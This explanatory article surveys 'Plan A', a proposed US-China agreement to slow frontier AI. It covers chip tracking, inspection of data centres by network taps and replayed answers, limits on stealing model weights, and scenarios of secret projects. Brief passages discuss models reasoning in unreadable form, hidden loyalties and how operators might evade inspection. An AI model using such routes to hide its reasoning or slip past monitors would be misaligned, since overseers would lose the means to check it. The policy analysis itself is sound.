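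Under Plan A, a company that found a better algorithm would have to share it with its competitors immediately, so it would gain little by looking for one. The supplement gives the example of a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. People can check this text for signs of trouble, but a company might get a stronger model by letting it reason in a form nobody can read. Today each company has a reason to explore that design in case a rival does so first, but under Plan A each could see that no rival was trying.

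Sharing could speed up the whole field, as it was meant to do for wartime penicillin, so Plan A also limits how fast companies may improve their algorithms and relies more on additional chips for progress.

Open research would also make it hard for a company or government to give a model secret loyalties, because outsiders could trace how it was trained. But a company might avoid studying its models' misbehaviour if it could not keep embarrassing results private.

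The group compared four levels of openness and made what it calls very rough estimates of how much progress in algorithms would leak to secret projects:

| Option | Share that leaks | Can the public judge whether a model is safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish nearly all research | 67% | Yes |
| Researchers work inside secure sites, and auditors publish edited reports | 47% | Depends on the editing |
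| Researchers and auditors may not leave the sites or send information out | 14% | No |
| Large-scale research stops | No new algorithms to leak | No new models to judge |

It recommends the leakiest option because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

### Finding the chips

Everything else in Plan A depends on knowing where the chips are. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also describes computing hardware as one of the most promising things to check, partly because frontier AI requires it.

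New chips would be easier to track than existing ones, because only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design them, and only a few factories in Taiwan, the United States and China make them. Inspectors from both countries would watch the factories and make sure chips went only to licensed buyers. Most existing chips are in data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power station produces, and inspectors would find many of the others through sales records. Owners would then move their chips to licensed sites that the other country's auditors could enter.

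The AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips this way, according to Astral Codex Ten. Rodriguez and Cox say about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. No government has tried such a search, and a country that wanted to hide chips could start falsifying its sales records before the talks began.

### Checking what the chips are doing

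During the first pause, inspectors would have to confirm that data centres were only running existing models, not training new ones. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, outlines a method that does not require either side to trust the other's chips. In simplified form it works like this:

1. The owner declares which models the chips are running and deposits a frozen copy of each.
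2. Devices on the network cables, called taps, record a digital fingerprint of the data that goes in and out.
3. Inspectors pick some of the model's answers at random and repeat the same requests on a small, sealed cluster of their own.
4. If the frozen copy does not produce exactly the same answers, the chips were doing something the owner did not declare.

Suppose inspectors repeat one answer in 10,000, and an operator fakes 50,000 answers to free up chips for secret training. The inspectors would have only about a 0.7% chance of missing every fake. They can therefore catch large-scale cheating while repeating only a tiny part of the work.

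Once training resumed, companies would need two kinds of data centre. One would run approved models for customers and release only the models' answers. The other would be for research, with monitoring devices from both governments and a cap of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data, to make it hard to steal model weights. At that rate, a thief using the whole connection could still copy a 10-terabyte model in about four months, so the inspectors would also have to read the public log of outgoing data. Astral Codex Ten writes that stealing a model over the network would take decades, but that is true only of models of 600 terabytes or more.

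Rodriguez and Cox report that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that checks would later add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a site's connections to the outside world cost much less, at under 0.01% of the site's cost. Tapping the connections between chips inside the site is harder because they carry far more data.

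Nobody has a complete verification system yet, but one could be ready in one to two years, according to Astral Codex Ten. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out a design so that other engineers can look for weaknesses on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. Only four of 17 engineering tasks were active, according to a status report by the hardware firm Amodo that is cited by the developers of *Fides*, an open-source test version of one kind of tap. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls for more teams to build rival designs and for testers who publish their failures as well as their successes.

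Governments could still begin with a cruder pause on all large-scale research. The supplement suggests they would need only declarations and physical inspections to verify it, without access to the software. The finer checks become essential when training resumes and inspectors have to tell permitted runs from forbidden ones.

### Destroying new data centres if the deal fails

If the agreement collapsed after some years, both countries could restart the race with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as they would have had without it, and progress would be correspondingly faster. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen credits this objection to Tom Davidson of Forethought, who calls the extra compute "dry tinder".

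The plan's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them. In the story, China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal fails, American and Canadian forces move to take the Chinese sites, and China destroys its own chips to keep them from the Americans. The same happens in reverse in Mongolia, and both countries end up with roughly the compute they had before the deal.

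The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 also used geography as a safeguard, but under its plan each country could seize a working atomic plant on its own soil. Destroying the chips improves on that, provided the owner acts before they are seized. A government that expected the deal to fail would gain most by seizing its rival's data centres before anyone could destroy them, which could turn a diplomatic quarrel into a military one. Destroying the chips also would not undo the progress in algorithms, because everyone would already have read them.

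Larsen mentions a variant that would slow progress mainly by limiting compute and would restrict algorithms less. It would build up less potential for a sudden burst of progress, and inspectors could enforce it more easily because chips are easier to track than algorithmic ideas. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could alone gain 15 to 30 years.

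### How long a secret project would take

Suppose a secret project holds 1% of the world's AI compute when the deal begins and open projects hold the other 99%. If the open projects could train a dangerously capable model in three months using all their compute, the secret project would need 99 times as long, or almost 25 years.

Better algorithms shorten that time, because they reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. If the secret project is willing to train for a year, it needs algorithms about 25 times as efficient as at the start. That takes 4.6 halvings of the compute requirement, since 2 to the power of 4.6 is about 25. The result depends heavily on how fast the halvings come:

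| Compute requirement halves every | Secret project finishes after |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 4 years |
| 18 months | 8 years |
| 2 years | 10 years |
| 3 years | 15 years |

The AI Futures Project calculates that a project with 1.5% of the compute would need more than a decade, according to Astral Codex Ten. In this example, even a project with 1% of the compute would take a decade only if the compute required halved about every two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three published estimates of the halving time, all six to eight months, but argues that the two for training are misleading and accepts only the third, which is for the efficiency of running models. If the compute required for training halves anywhere near that fast, the two governments will have to slow research on algorithms as well as count chips.

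The secret project would probably not get every improvement. If two thirds of them leaked, as the group estimates for fully open research, and the project discovered none itself, ten years would become about fifteen. Some would also be of little use to it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from a few changes that work best in very large training runs.

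Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models and found that differences in training compute explain 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier, so a project with 1% of the compute should stay far behind the leaders. But they also found that better techniques greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. That could help a secret project, which only has to reach the level at which its models can improve themselves.

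A secret project's shortage of compute would also matter less if the open projects had paused at a capability ceiling. In the story's default forecast, only two months separate AI that outperforms top human experts from superintelligence. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes this figure from the plan as a reason not to publish model weights, since a secret project with strong enough weights could skip most of the work. If the other countries noticed in time, they could use their much larger supply of compute to overtake the secret project, but that would restart the race.

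One reader of the announcement wanted to restrict publication instead, as governments have done with radar and nuclear weapons, because an efficient enough algorithm could make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. Another commenter replied that Chinese and American officials would still learn of such an algorithm, and that either government could then use it in secret. Restricting publication would have some value because it would keep the algorithm from smaller groups, but it would not ensure that the two governments kept to the agreement.

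### The odds its authors give

The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, Rodriguez and Cox report. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees a chance of about 15% of total catastrophe, which he compares to Russian roulette. He still prefers it to every alternative he knows. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, estimates the chance of a great future under three policies:

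| Policy | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten years of Plan A, carried out well | 95% |
| Ten years of strict compute limits with no exception for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

The 95% figure is too high to be consistent with Kokotajlo's 15% risk estimate, presumably because it applies only if governments carry out the plan well. All these numbers are personal judgements. The gap between the first two rows also depends on regulators being able to tell safety research from capabilities research, and the same difficulty arises with Anthropic's 14-day rule.

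Lawfare noted in August that Kokotajlo had already revised his estimate of adoption. He was encouraged by the July statement in which AI company employees asked for the means to slow development. He also regretted that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Like ChinaTalk, he expects this to slow Chinese developers too. His shorter-term suggestions include tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to use perhaps 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research.

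### Who would decide what is safe

Inspectors can show that a company trained a model, but someone still has to decide whether that was safe. Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, with no international regulator, and the other countries could see the results. If one country disliked what another was doing, they would talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this openness as the main way the countries would decide on rules.

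In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, one of the authors replies to a critic who wanted a proper procedure. The group had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better design. But it thinks openness and the threat of destroying compute would improve matters even if governments improvised case by case.

Open evidence would help, as it did when Allied shipping officials compared their import programmes in 1918. But those officials could check most requests against a known number of ships, whereas two governments could read the same safety tests and honestly disagree about whether the next model was too dangerous. The plan defaults to caution, because the ceiling rises only if both countries agree, but a government that kept losing the argument might leave.

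### Why the two governments would agree

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan simplifies politics in both countries. Beijing supports international work on AI safety, but it also insists on sovereignty and self-reliance and sees AI as a way to strengthen the state. The US president would have to compel the AI companies, reorganise the country's data centres, negotiate inspections and bind the country for a decade.

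Plan A is most convincing on why China would agree. If China is losing the race, an enforced tie is better for it than second place. But the same reasoning gives the United States less to gain, and Plan A expects the leading American companies to oppose the deal strongly. It relies on American leaders seeing that if they win, they could lose control of AI, or a few people could use it to take control of the country. President Trump rejected much milder limits in September, so for now Washington is at least as much of an obstacle as Beijing.

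A country might also sign and cheat. Readers pointed out to the AI Futures Project that China could join, keep a secret project and benefit even if that project failed, because the deal would still have slowed the United States. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports the reply that frontier companies already run several AGI projects largely in secret. Some cheating would therefore not make the deal worse than no deal, provided the secret project stayed small.

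Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. He imagines hundreds of officials in constant contact, planning together despite their mistrust, instead of signing a treaty and going home. The wartime alliance showed that enemies can become partners quickly, but Plan A would require far more openness than that alliance had.

A reader of the July announcement doubted that an alarmed president would choose a deal, because taking over the AI companies would be a simpler campaign promise.

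### Surveillance and lost benefits

Critics also fear that governments could not control compute without monitoring everyone's computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules would cover specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100, which costs about $40,000, not phones or laptops. Replacing one specialised chip with hundreds of ordinary ones would be slow and expensive. Under the transparency supplement, businesses could use models somewhat behind the frontier without anyone storing their conversations, but the data centres would keep records of riskier work, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics.

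That reply holds for the first years, but Astral Codex Ten's own guide to the plan says that if chips and algorithms keep improving, a university's computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Governments would then have to monitor many more people or give up on the agreement.

Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, arguing that people must avoid the risks to get the growth. In the story, the American economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a share of the proceeds. Countries agree to limit growth to one doubling a year, partly because uneven growth could restart the contest for power. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American economy would become nine times larger relative to China's in ten years.

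These forecasts assume AI that can replace nearly all workers. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible because he does not believe superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence soon, concedes that people who do not expect it soon should oppose the plan, since they would be giving up a lot to avoid a danger they consider remote.

### MIRI's draft agreement for a halt

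In 2025 MIRI published a draft agreement for the halt it wants the United States and China to lead. The draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would let people keep using today's AI.

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pauses, then resumes under a rising ceiling | Stays below fixed limits on compute |
| Research | Companies publish it | Governments restrict dangerous research |
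| If a country cheats | Both sides lose their new data centres | Sanctions or destruction of infrastructure |
| End | Around 2040, if alignment is solved | When the risks are gone, with no date |

In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher adds an international body to monitor AI and enforce the bans. He admits that telling harmless AI work from dangerous work would be hard, and that some verification methods may not be feasible. Still, a limit on the size of training runs is easier to check than Plan A's later stages, because any run above the limit is a violation in itself.

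Plan A expresses some sympathy for a halt but expects that even a well-run one would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. It cites the START treaties, which limited American and Soviet, later Russian, nuclear weapons and fell apart after about thirty years. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 40% chance of failing within ten years and 72% within 25. Plan A favors using the years of calm to make progress on alignment with the help of stronger AI.

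Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he doubts that it would work. He thinks people who rely on AI help with alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and continue when they should stop. He still sees some value in trying, because the results might persuade leaders to halt AI development instead.

A halt would probably slow improvements in algorithms, which in the example above could add years to a secret project. But the rest of the world would have no stronger AI of its own, so a secret project that succeeded would gain a larger advantage than under Plan A.

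### When a halt could end

MIRI's condition for resuming development is that it no longer carries catastrophic risks. That is the right concern, but the condition is hard to apply because governments that disagreed about the risks would also disagree about whether it had been met. A fixed date would avoid that dispute, though the world might be no safer by then.

Plan A argues that the best version of a halt would have two steps. Governments would first stop making frontier AI more capable and then, after several years of planning, resume along a safer path. In the discussion of the announcement, one author listed changes that could make the world readier: better public understanding, open-source lie detectors, monitoring that protects privacy, and rules that make developers prove their models safe. Governments could adopt those rules on the day they signed the agreement, but they would still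 have to decide how much evidence is enough.

A reader suggested waiting until genetic or other technology had made people intelligent enough to solve alignment themselves. The author replied that raising the intelligence of the whole population would almost certainly take more than 30 years, longer than the authors expect any agreement to last.
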